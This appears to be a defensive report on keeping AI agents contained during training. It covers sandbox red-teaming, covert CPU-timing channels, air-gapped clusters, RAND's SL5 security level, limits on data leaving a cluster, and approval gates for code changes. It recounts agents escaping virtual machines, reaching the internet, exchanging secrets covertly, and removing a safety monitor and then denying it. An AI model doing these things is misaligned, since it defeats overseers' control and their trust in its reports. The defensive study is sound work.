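During the September pause, OpenAI red-teamed its containment by having teams of agents attack it to find weaknesses. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. The campaign used "hundreds of billions of tokens" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*), which is more text than a million novels.

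OpenAI gave the attacking agents favourable conditions. They ran on some of its most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and had the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. Some tests assumed that the inner layers had already failed, so the agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host, and had to try to reach the internet from there. This is the right way to test a layered defence. Otherwise, an outer layer may seem to work only because the inner layers stop attacks first.

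DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection. In one case, an agent reached an authentication service through a connection that the firewall allowed, then got that service to retrieve an outside web address for it. The package service had the same basic weakness in July, and OpenAI's later changes had not removed it from the services that stayed connected.

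Agents also combined several flaws to escape from virtual machines and run code on the host. Two agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer exchanged test secrets through a side channel, an unintended way to pass information, by using the timing of their shared processor. They had no network link and no shared writable files. A network monitor would not have detected the exchange because it produced no network traffic. Tom's Hardware reports three other covert channels, all of which also relied on something the sandboxes shared.

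The side channel matters because the July agents did much of their damage by cooperating. But it is weaker evidence of danger than the virtual machine escapes. Researchers demonstrated a similar channel between rented cloud machines in 2017, both agents have to take part, and most of the channels are slow. In most of these tests, OpenAI had also pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it. The result therefore shows that current models can operate such a channel with help, but not that one would set it up unprompted during a training run.

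During the same exercise, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, compression software that Google developed and many web servers use. An attacker could run code on an affected system by sending it malicious compressed data. The maintainers published corrected versions on 21 October. Diario TI reports that researchers at the security firm Imperva reproduced the attack against a standard version of one popular server program. Because of flaws like this, another of OpenAI's August rules requires strong isolation for software that only processes a model's output, as well as for software that runs its code.

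The overall result is harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says the agents discovered no way onto the internet that was both easy to exploit and possible to hide from its monitors. This leaves open the possibility that they found routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy routes on which the monitors would have caught them. TechCentral.ie omits both qualifications and reports that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches all attempts to bypass security, which OpenAI's statement does not say.

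The claim is also self-reported. The favourable conditions give it some weight, since agents without source code would have had a harder time finding flaws. But OpenAI ran the tests on purpose-built copies of its infrastructure, which are better for finding design flaws than installation mistakes. Wrong settings caused both the September escape and the open connection at Irregular, and a copy built carefully for a test might well not have contained either mistake. Diario TI also relays a report that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This could mean that few were left, or that these particular models couldn't find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

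The claim relies on OpenAI's monitors, which did not do especially well in the closest thing they have had to an independent test. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* describes this pilot exercise, in which outside researchers examined how OpenAI watches the agents its own staff use. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this. The exercise covered agents at work inside the company, not models in training, where coverage may be better.

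OpenAI has since reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made it part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether a training run or test can go ahead. A one-off campaign would have gone out of date with the next model or infrastructure change.

### What Anthropic switched off

Anthropic made a similar but apparently smaller change about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Reports differ on its scope. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. Infocom reports that Anthropic began to restrict access for its newest models, and does not say the restriction applied only to evaluations. Ghaffary's article describes a restriction on some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training.

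Anthropic appears to have cut off at least some live web access in internal tests, perhaps only for its newest models. None of the three reports mentions Anthropic training its models offline, which is the main part of OpenAI's policy. Nor do they mention tests at outside firms such as Irregular, or everyday work by Anthropic's staff, which accounted for some of the behaviour the company disclosed on 9 October.

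Moving evaluations offline also makes safety research harder. Because its models had access to real websites, Anthropic learned that they would submit sensitive forms and get round access restrictions. The same behaviour would harm nobody in an offline test, but testers would see it only if they had built a convincing form, with something at stake, into the saved copy of the web. The UK AI Security Institute left its July test online for a related reason. OpenAI's wording, which refers to moving "most evaluation" offline, allows exceptions of this kind.

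### Whether sandboxing is enough

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) appeared on 30 September, three weeks before OpenAI described its new defences. Matthew Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries not to work on AI, and he presents himself mostly as assessing other people's arguments. His account of the July incident contains evidence for both answers. The agents needed a chain of previously unknown flaws to escape, which suggests that even a tightly restricted sandbox can fail. But Green also points out that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, which suggests ordinary carelessness.

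The chief executive of the software vendor Coder argues for carelessness in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He thinks that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome in July, and that the industry's real trouble is that it cannot tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He recommends a published scale that rates each barrier from 0 to 4:

| Score | What enforces the barrier |
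|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation, so it can ignore the barrier |
| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator could reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, in a way that nobody can reverse once it is in force |
| 4 | The structure of the system itself |

The scale helps explain the September escape. A filter on address lookups would probably score 2, meaning it protects fairly well against the agent but not at all against an operator who misconfigures it. A physical air gap would presumably score 4.

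He is probably right about July, since a sandbox with no path to an online package service would have blocked the route the agents took. But the red-teaming results are evidence against extending his argument to sandboxes in general. By late September OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation, and its agents still escaped from virtual machines. Those agents had source code and a great deal of computing power, so a model in an ordinary training run would be less likely to escape, but a developer still should not assume that a sandbox alone will contain a model of this ability.

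It is also hard to keep a sandbox "properly configured". In a September post quoted by UNN, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer says that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. He considers sandboxing solvable but not simple. If he is right about the pace of change, a sandbox that passes inspection could have a new opening two days later, and no improvement to the virtual machines would prevent that.

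It is not yet clear whether the full set of layers is enough. Green mentions that outside investigators continue to find traces of further agent activity on public websites, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity since July. Most of this activity may predate the new defences, so it is weak evidence about whether they work, but it suggests that there have been more escapes than the known ones.

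OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing by itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, treats it as one safeguard alongside alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring. Alignment is the least dependable of these for a model still in training, because the training meant to produce it isn't finished. Developers therefore have to rely more on containment and monitoring during training than after release. The services that OpenAI's agents found easiest to attack are the ones that stay online for monitoring and daily operation.

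## Physical air gaps around a training cluster

A physical air gap removes the outside connections that OpenAI kept for monitoring and daily operation, along with any wireless or management link. No frontier developer appears to train this way yet. The closest thing to a blueprint comes from people trying to stop foreign governments from stealing models. The October letter was motivated by a different concern, but both concerns call for much the same facility.

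### How a disconnected cluster would run

A connected cluster can download a newer version of PyTorch in seconds. For an air-gapped cluster, somebody first downloads it on an ordinary computer outside, along with every package it depends on, and copies the files to a disk. The disk goes to a transfer station, a separate computer at the edge of the site that checks the files' signatures and scans them for malicious code. Staff copy the files that pass onto a second disk, which never leaves the site, and load them into a package library inside the cluster, from which every machine installs its software. The library does the same job as OpenAI's package service did in July, but it has no internet connection for an agent to find.

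A site that receives data steadily could use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in one direction only. Typically, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side can't request missing data, so the sender has to transmit everything with some redundancy. A diode controls only the direction of travel, so the site still needs to check the files.

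The cluster also needs its own version of the services it would normally get from elsewhere, such as logins, the clock, the code repository and address lookups. Moving these inside is a lot of work, especially for a developer like the one in *Thomson*, whose supporting services are hosted by a different company from its accelerators. But it makes some mistakes harmless. The wrong address-lookup setting that let an agent out on 20 September would have had no effect in an air-gapped cluster, because the query could not have left the cluster.

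Outward traffic is harder to handle because engineers elsewhere in the company want to see how a run is going. A diode pointing outward lets them watch the run but not send anything back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests using diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate, disconnected network where an intruder could not edit them. But an outward diode could also carry the weights out, so it needs a speed cap too. Anything too big for the capped line leaves on encrypted media that staff check and record.

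Anyone who starts, changes or repairs a run has to work inside, because a remote login would be a two-way link. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes shielded, windowless rooms without wireless devices, where staff enter through interlocking doors and at least two authorised people must always be present.

Hardware needs the same care as software. Staff inspect new parts before installing them and escort suppliers' technicians while they work. Failed drives should stay on site, since they may still hold part of the model. RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device, even one that might fix a critical system that is down. It also wants frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics.

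### RAND's fifth level and what came after it

RAND sorts security into five levels according to the attackers each could plausibly stop. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. At this level a developer keeps every copy of the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside a specialised tamper-proof device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND expected training and any research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on the isolated network.

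No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, across all cables, disks and documents combined. Several people must approve each transfer, and any disk used in a transfer may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. Armed guards protect the site. The developer also has eight independent layers of defence, each of which should work even if the other seven have failed.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, has since proposed a national effort to achieve it. The more than 30 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much of SL5 is necessary. Some thought that SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. They disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity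 the most. SL5 is a careful synthesis of expert opinion that nobody has tested as a design.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the idea into something developers could build, and the document by Thiergart and colleagues is its first draft standard. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, but this doesn't mean either company endorses it.

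RAND dealt only with theft of the weights. The draft also covers a developer's research, the data going into its models and the outputs coming from them, and is meant to prevent tampering as well as theft. It divides the disconnected system into a broad outer network, where researchers work, and small "weight enclaves" inside it, where the model runs. Each enclave is within a single facility. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Code that a model writes for an experiment it has designed runs outside the enclave, in a confined space with few privileges. This is a sensible way to handle researchers' constant changes, because most of those changes happen away from the weights.

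The draft is looser than a strict air gap in that its outer network may span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues call this network air-gapped, but some of its cables may cross ground that the developer doesn't control. They list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

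Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, and anything too large for an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. These rules may prevent training a single model across several sites. One "speculative" workaround in the draft is for couriers to carry disks between sites every day to keep the copies of a model in sync during RL.

The American government has begun similar work. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note from August, the standards agency NIST has published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security.

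### How slow a link has to be

Bulk is one of the main things protecting the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation, and that it is hard to move unnoticed. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing link gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy it:

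| Outgoing speed | Full copy (1 TB) | Copy at 4 bits per parameter (500 GB) | A tenth of the full size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 1 kbit/s | 254 years | 127 years | 25 years |

The last two columns matter because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models compressed to four bits per parameter still perform decently, and that even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, a thief could copy the useful part in nine days over a 1 Mbit/s link, which is slower than most home connections.

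The limit has to be in the hardware, for instance a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting. A hardware limit also holds even if nobody notices the theft. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the total outgoing rate to around 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kbit/s, so a full copy would take 20 years and a tenth of one would take two. At SL5, RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month, which also counts data on disks. A thief who used all of it could remove a tenth of the model in two months, so the allowance is rather generous for a model of this size, though RAND expected models to grow. The slower network cap from SL4 also still applies at SL5, and people have to approve what leaves.

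A slow link also limits what engineers can see. At 1 kbit/s, about 11 megabytes can leave the cluster each day, which is enough for the main measurements of a training run but far too little for full transcripts from thousands of agents. Monitors that read transcripts would have to run inside the air gap.

Internal use of a finished model is harder to fit through such a link. The draft standard's limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls otherwise. The assumption may well fail for heavy users. OpenAI's red-teaming in September consumed hundreds of billions of tokens, and 100 billion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, come to 400 gigabytes. That is close to the size of a model, though not all of it was output and much of it could have stayed inside the enclave.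 To reduce the output, the draft suggests sending out only summaries, or answers without the model's reasoning.

A rate limit makes large thefts slow, but it doesn't stop short commands. A command of 200 characters is 1,600 bits and takes 1.6 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s. If a computer at the other end of the link carried out commands, a model could use it to delete files or start a program, just as it could over a fast connection. Preventing harmful actions requires that nothing at the far end acts on what it receives. An outgoing line could safely end at a screen that displays a run's measurements, for example, but not at a server that accepts instructions.

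Research secrets can also be small. A page of notes on a better training method would cross the same link in under half a minute, and an engineer could remember it. In a later report, RAND extends the five levels to such insights and finds them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Classified computing as a precedent

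Governments have long run powerful computers away from the internet, and at least one of these machines now runs a frontier developer's model. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model by hand in May 2025. The weights were carried in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, for installation on a supercomputer called Venado.

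Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirms that Venado runs o3 on a classified network but doesn't mention how the weights got there, so the detail about the briefcases relies on Keating's account. Venado may not yet have been on the classified network when the briefcases arrived. Keating says it moved to that network in August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move as under way in May.

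The case shows that a developer can get a large model across an air gap and that people will use it there. The laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. It is much weaker evidence about training. To run a finished model, staff carry the weights in once and perhaps replace them when a better version comes out. The users are on the same closed network, so their questions and the model's answers never have to cross the gap. A training run needs constant deliveries from outside, and the weights have to come out at the end. Training also needs more hardware. Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor with an accelerator, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators.

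The gap at Los Alamos also protects nuclear weapons data rather than the model, o3, which OpenAI still had copies of elsewhere and was serving to the public. Most existing arguments for air-gapped AI are likewise about protecting the data that organisations give the model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends isolated models mainly so that organisations don't have to send sensitive information to a cloud provider.

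Disconnecting a machine that people already use is disruptive. Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of research projects, and that this was a big reason Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A developer would probably do better to build a separate disconnected cluster than to convert one that everybody depends on.

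Isolated systems have been breached. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It most likely came in on removable media, through the kind of transfer that every air-gapped site needs.

### The model still has to be sold

The main objection to air-gapping is commercial, because customers reach a model over the internet and a developer that wants to sell it has to copy the weights out of the isolated cluster into many connected data centres. Thieves will target the copy that is easiest to steal. RAND acknowledges in general terms that protecting one system well doesn't stop attackers from stealing the weights if less secure copies exist. One of the SL5 Task Force's leaders said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

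RAND proposes running models that are on sale on tamper-proof devices that don't reveal the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and a developer would need many such devices to serve the public. Without these devices or something similar, an air gap around the training cluster does little to stop anyone from stealing a model already on sale.

But a developer has many models that it doesn't sell, including half-trained versions, experiments that never become products, and versions without the safeguards that customers get, like the ones OpenAI was testing in July. None of these has to leave the air-gapped cluster. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should urgently secure their most advanced internal models, partly because such a model could itself become an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues also expect internal models to become more important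 commercially, with more of their value coming from the research they do inside the company than from paying customers. If that happens, a developer might keep its best model disconnected for a long time. But this is a forecast from a group that wants developers to build isolated sites, and it supports their case.

This reply is much stronger for escapes than for theft. An air gap protects against theft only until the model is released. If a company starts selling a model three months after training it, a thief can wait three months, although keeping rivals a few months behind may be valuable in a fast-moving field. By contrast, the agents that got out of OpenAI's systems between May and September did so during training and testing, which an air gap could cover in full. What happens after release is a separate problem, and by then the developer has at least finished the model's safety training.

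The release itself needs care because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, which makes the limits on cables irrelevant during export. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights. At SL5, it would let the weights leave the isolated network only inside the tamper-proof device. A developer without such a device would have to rely on encryption, guards and something like the Los Alamos briefcases in reverse.

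### What a gap leaves open

An air gap does not stop insiders, because they already work inside it. RAND's experts put a top state's chance of success at more than 80% each for bribery, extortion and getting its own candidate hired. These estimates are for an arbitrary target, so a site where nobody ever works alone should do better. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

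Tampered supplies arrive through ordinary deliveries. The draft standard calls for X-ray examination and electrical testing of critical hardware, and for accelerators that keep their memory private even from the computer they are plugged into. Current chips fall short of this, and their makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to change a chip, so a developer that wants more secure ones has to request them long before it builds the cluster.

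Poisoned data is harder to spot than a tampered chip, because a harmful training example can look like any other text. The draft requires a physically separate staging area where incoming data waits for automated screening, and people must review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

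An air gap also does not prevent movement between machines inside it, such as the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Weight enclaves would help, since an agent that controlled the outer network would still have to get into the enclave to reach the model or its training code. However, the draft contains no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model. The stated reason is that defences against states would largely work against such a model too. The omission is surprising because the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* presents containment of frontier AI development as part of the project's purpose. A later version may add such measures.

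A disconnected cluster could in one way be easier to attack from inside, because every security fix has to arrive by disk and pass through the transfer station. Publicly known flaws, like the one behind the 19 July takeover, may therefore stay unpatched longer than on a connected machine.

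## Human approval of code and configuration changes

An air gap controls how a change gets into a cluster, but somebody still has to decide whether the change should take effect. Software companies already have most of the tools and procedures for this. Programmers usually propose a change, known as a pull request, instead of editing a live system directly, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the main copy of the code. An approval gate makes this review compulsory.

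### One change on its way to the cluster

Suppose the sandboxes in an RL run keep timing out while they load files, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent edits 40 lines of the program that starts the sandboxes, and the gate receives a diff, which lists the lines the agent removed and added. But if one new line fetches a software package, the reviewer sees the package's name and not its contents. An author can also spread a harmful change over several diffs that each look harmless, and someone who edits the files directly on a machine doesn't produce a diff.

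The gate also records the author of each change. When an agent writes the change, both the agent and the engineer who gave it the task should count as authors. If only the agent counts, the engineer can request a change and then approve it alone.

Automated tests run next. They are good at catching ordinary mistakes, but an author who can edit the tests can make them pass. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists faked tests and incomplete work among the known faults of AI output. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to check. A fix that stopped the timeouts by opening a new network route would probably pass.

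Then a reviewer reads the diff. The reviewer should be independent, having neither written the change nor directed the agent. Authors can evade this review by asking a friend who approves without reading, or by editing the code after approval. The gate can block late edits by cancelling every approval when the diff changes, but it can't ensure that reviewers read the diff.

Because these 40 lines affect a sandbox, the two-person rule requires a second approver. This adds little if the second person sees the first approval and simply follows it. The rule also fails if one thief has two people's logins. Agents at OpenAI read stored credentials in July, so each approval should require the approver to touch a physical key, which software on the cluster cannot do.

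After both approvals, the code goes to a build server that its authors can't log in to. The server turns the code into a runnable package and adds a digital signature, which it computes from the package and a secret key. Changing even one character of the package makes the signature invalid. The signature proves where the package came from but not that it is safe. Anyone who controls the server or the key can sign whatever they like, and the server will also sign a tampered outside package if the approved code includes one.

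Finally, the cluster checks each program for a valid signature and doesn't start any program without one. This check would have protected OpenAI's machines from the software image that an agent swapped on 9 July. It doesn't cover scripts or settings that a signed program reads after it starts, and it may accept an old signed version with a known flaw. An administrator can also switch it off, and agents gained administrator rights on 19 July.

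A permanent log records who proposed the change, who approved it and where the package ran. It belongs on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits. The log doesn't stop anything by itself, and it is of little use if nobody reads it.

### Emergency changes

Most organisations keep an emergency route for changes that can't wait for a second approver, such as when a training run crashes at night and leaves thousands of accelerators idle. This route may be the easiest way to bypass approval, because using it is legitimate. An attacker only needs to cause an emergency or something that looks like one. Agents' traffic caused the July outage of OpenAI's package service, and agents soon got out through the rebuilt version too.

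In an emergency, it helps to treat stopping a system differently from changing it. Any one person on call should be able to halt a run or cut a connection without asking, since a mistaken stop only delays work. Reverting to the previous signed version is nearly as safe if that version has no known security flaw. New code or settings should still need approval from a second person, drawn from a rota that covers nights, and should expire after a few hours unless someone reviews them properly. Managers should count how often staff use the emergency route, because engineers under pressure tend to use whichever route is quickest.

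### Why settings need their own gate

The same signed software can behave very differently under different settings. Changing one line in a settings file may make a firewall that blocked every outside address block none, with no change to its code. An approval gate that covered only code would miss that change. The Vanguard USA reports that a misconfiguration let an OpenAI model reach the internet on 20 September.

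People often change settings through a web page or a typed command, and the new setting can take effect within seconds. The usual remedy is to keep all settings in files and require human approval for changes to those files, as for code. A separate program then compares the live system with the approved files and corrects any difference. Anyone who can pause that program can change the live system unnoticed, so pausing it should require approval too.

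A setting's effect is also hard to judge from its text. Two network rules can each look reasonable but together give an agent a way out, as happened with OpenAI's package service. So the gate should show reviewers the effect of a change, such as a list of every new destination that a sandbox could reach. Someone should then confirm the result by trying the connections from inside the sandbox.

Permissions are also configuration settings, and people loosen them when approval becomes a nuisance. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) looked at how OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent. A sizeable minority had allowed it to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. This permits almost anything, because Python is a general-purpose programming language. One settings file gave standing permission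 to launch Codex with its restrictions off. These users had largely removed the approval step without changing the agent's code.

### Sorting changes by risk

If every change needed two people, engineers would soon look for ways round the gate. A developer could instead sort changes by the harm they could do:

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A new chart of training progress; an experiment inside an existing sandbox with no new access | Automated tests and AI review, with people checking a random sample |
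| Shared | Training code that many runs use; a newer version of a package already in the cluster | One independent reviewer |
| Containment | Sandbox software; address lookups; a login's permissions | Two people, one of them a security specialist, and a test from inside the sandbox |
| Critical | A new outside connection; removing a monitor; changing the gate or its signing key; exporting weights | Two people from different teams using physical keys, with a named executive informed |

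The person who writes a change shouldn't choose its tier. Software can assign the tier based on the files and permissions the change touches, and move unclear cases up a tier. Changes to the software's rules belong in the critical tier, because anyone who can edit those rules can get a critical change classified as routine.

Some dangerous changes will still look routine. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor while copying existing code for an internal task and later wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. If an agent leaves a monitor out of a new copy, the diff may show only added lines, with no deletion for the reviewer to notice. An automatic test that stops any program of that type from starting without its monitor would be a better check. The agent's denial is also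 a good reason for reviewers not to rely on an author's summary of a change.

### What developers have said they do

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the most detailed account. Staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager, and GPT-4 suggests the narrowest role that would be enough. The requester checks the suggestion, and several people must approve the request if the role's policy requires it. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) adds that OpenAI tightly restricted access to its build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package code. OpenAI also used admission controller policies, which are rules a cluster applies before it starts a program. A signature check could run at this point, although MPost doesn't mention one.

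Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* reports that several people had to approve code before it was merged into the branch OpenAI used to deploy its infrastructure, and that OpenAI kept its settings in files that enforced the expected configuration. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports a similar approval rule for access to unreleased weights.

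On paper, this covers much of the gate described above, at least for infrastructure. Yet it didn't prevent the shared login that many of OpenAI's sandboxes were using by May 2026. Either the login never went through multi-party approval, or the approvers didn't see the problem. The 2024 accounts also date from when people still wrote most of the code.

More recent accounts describe people reading less of the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 75% or more for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thinks there is no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output, and recalls that people were still reading the code a model generation or so ago. Boris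 Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and puts Anthropic on its third step. Bodkin and colleagues summarise that step as one where automatic reviews protect the code, the company controls what goes into its agents, and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual remarks rather than company policy, and staff may still read sensitive code line by line.

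After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought back human judgement, but for whole workloads rather than individual changes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed each research workload before letting it resume, and that some were still waiting for safer environments in late August. This kind of review can catch a badly designed environment, but it won't catch a later edit to an approved workload unless edits also need approval.

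### Whether people can keep up

If a developer's staff and agents proposed 5,000 changes a day and each took 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours. That would occupy about 280 people full-time, at six hours of reading a day each. Requiring a second approver for every change would double the number of people.

The load looks more manageable when everyone who submits code shares it. The best measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company where developers averaged 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. At that rate, about 2,400 developers would produce 5,000 changes per working day, and each would have to read for around 40 minutes a day to review them. Many people could manage that, but if agents tripled the output, each developer would have to read for about two hours a day, and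 nobody can triple the number of qualified reviewers as quickly.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Total output, which also reflects other changes at the company, rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

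| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

When the load went up, reviewers approved more pull requests but did not examine more. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approvals without comment held at about half of all pull requests, so they made up a growing share of the remaining human review.

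The review figures are company-wide trends without a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the estimate for output. The company also made ordinary business software, and a frontier developer worried about sabotage might hold its reviewers to a stricter standard. But review weakened even though the company had plenty of money for tools and nobody seems to have set out to weaken it, because the target rewarded merged changes and nothing rewarded careful reading.

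Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code also got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A sensible approval gate would scrutinize those contributors' changes more closely than core members' changes, although many open-source projects have no staff whose job is to review.

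People who read AI-written code don't necessarily review it less strictly than other code. In a study by He and colleagues, it drew about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review, though He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. The number of changes that nobody reads is a more serious problem than lenient review.

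### How much reviewers catch

No frontier developer appears to have published the share of bad changes that its human reviewers catch. Indirect evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied is mildly reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, even as human review decreased. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many.

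These signs concern ordinary faults that somebody notices within days or weeks. An approval gate also has to stop changes that cause no visible trouble, such as one that opens a backdoor into the cluster or stops a monitor from reporting. Nobody reverts these changes, because nobody knows about them, so the figures would look much the same whether a company had none or a dozen.

Better measurements exist for AI reviewers doing a slightly different job. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks permission to act outside it. In the system that Trębacz and colleagues describe, a separate AI agent answers most of these requests instead of the user. In their illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need a decision. The reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person has to decide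 only three cases, compared with all 720 under manual approval.

In tests with artificial examples, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions induced by planted instructions, counting only the most serious kinds of attack. If five of the 5,000 daily changes were overeager in this way and the 90.3% rate carried over to code review, about one would get through every two days. For a single gate, that is a poor result if the change opens a network route, but tolerable if it only breaks a chart.

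Trębacz and colleagues do not present the system as a security guarantee, and in their tests both people and AI tools managed to mislead it into approving commands. They also do not expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They did not measure how people would have done on the same cases, so it is unclear whether switching to an AI reviewer reduced accuracy. They do say that, under manual approval, tired or inexpert users approve commands they don't fully understand.

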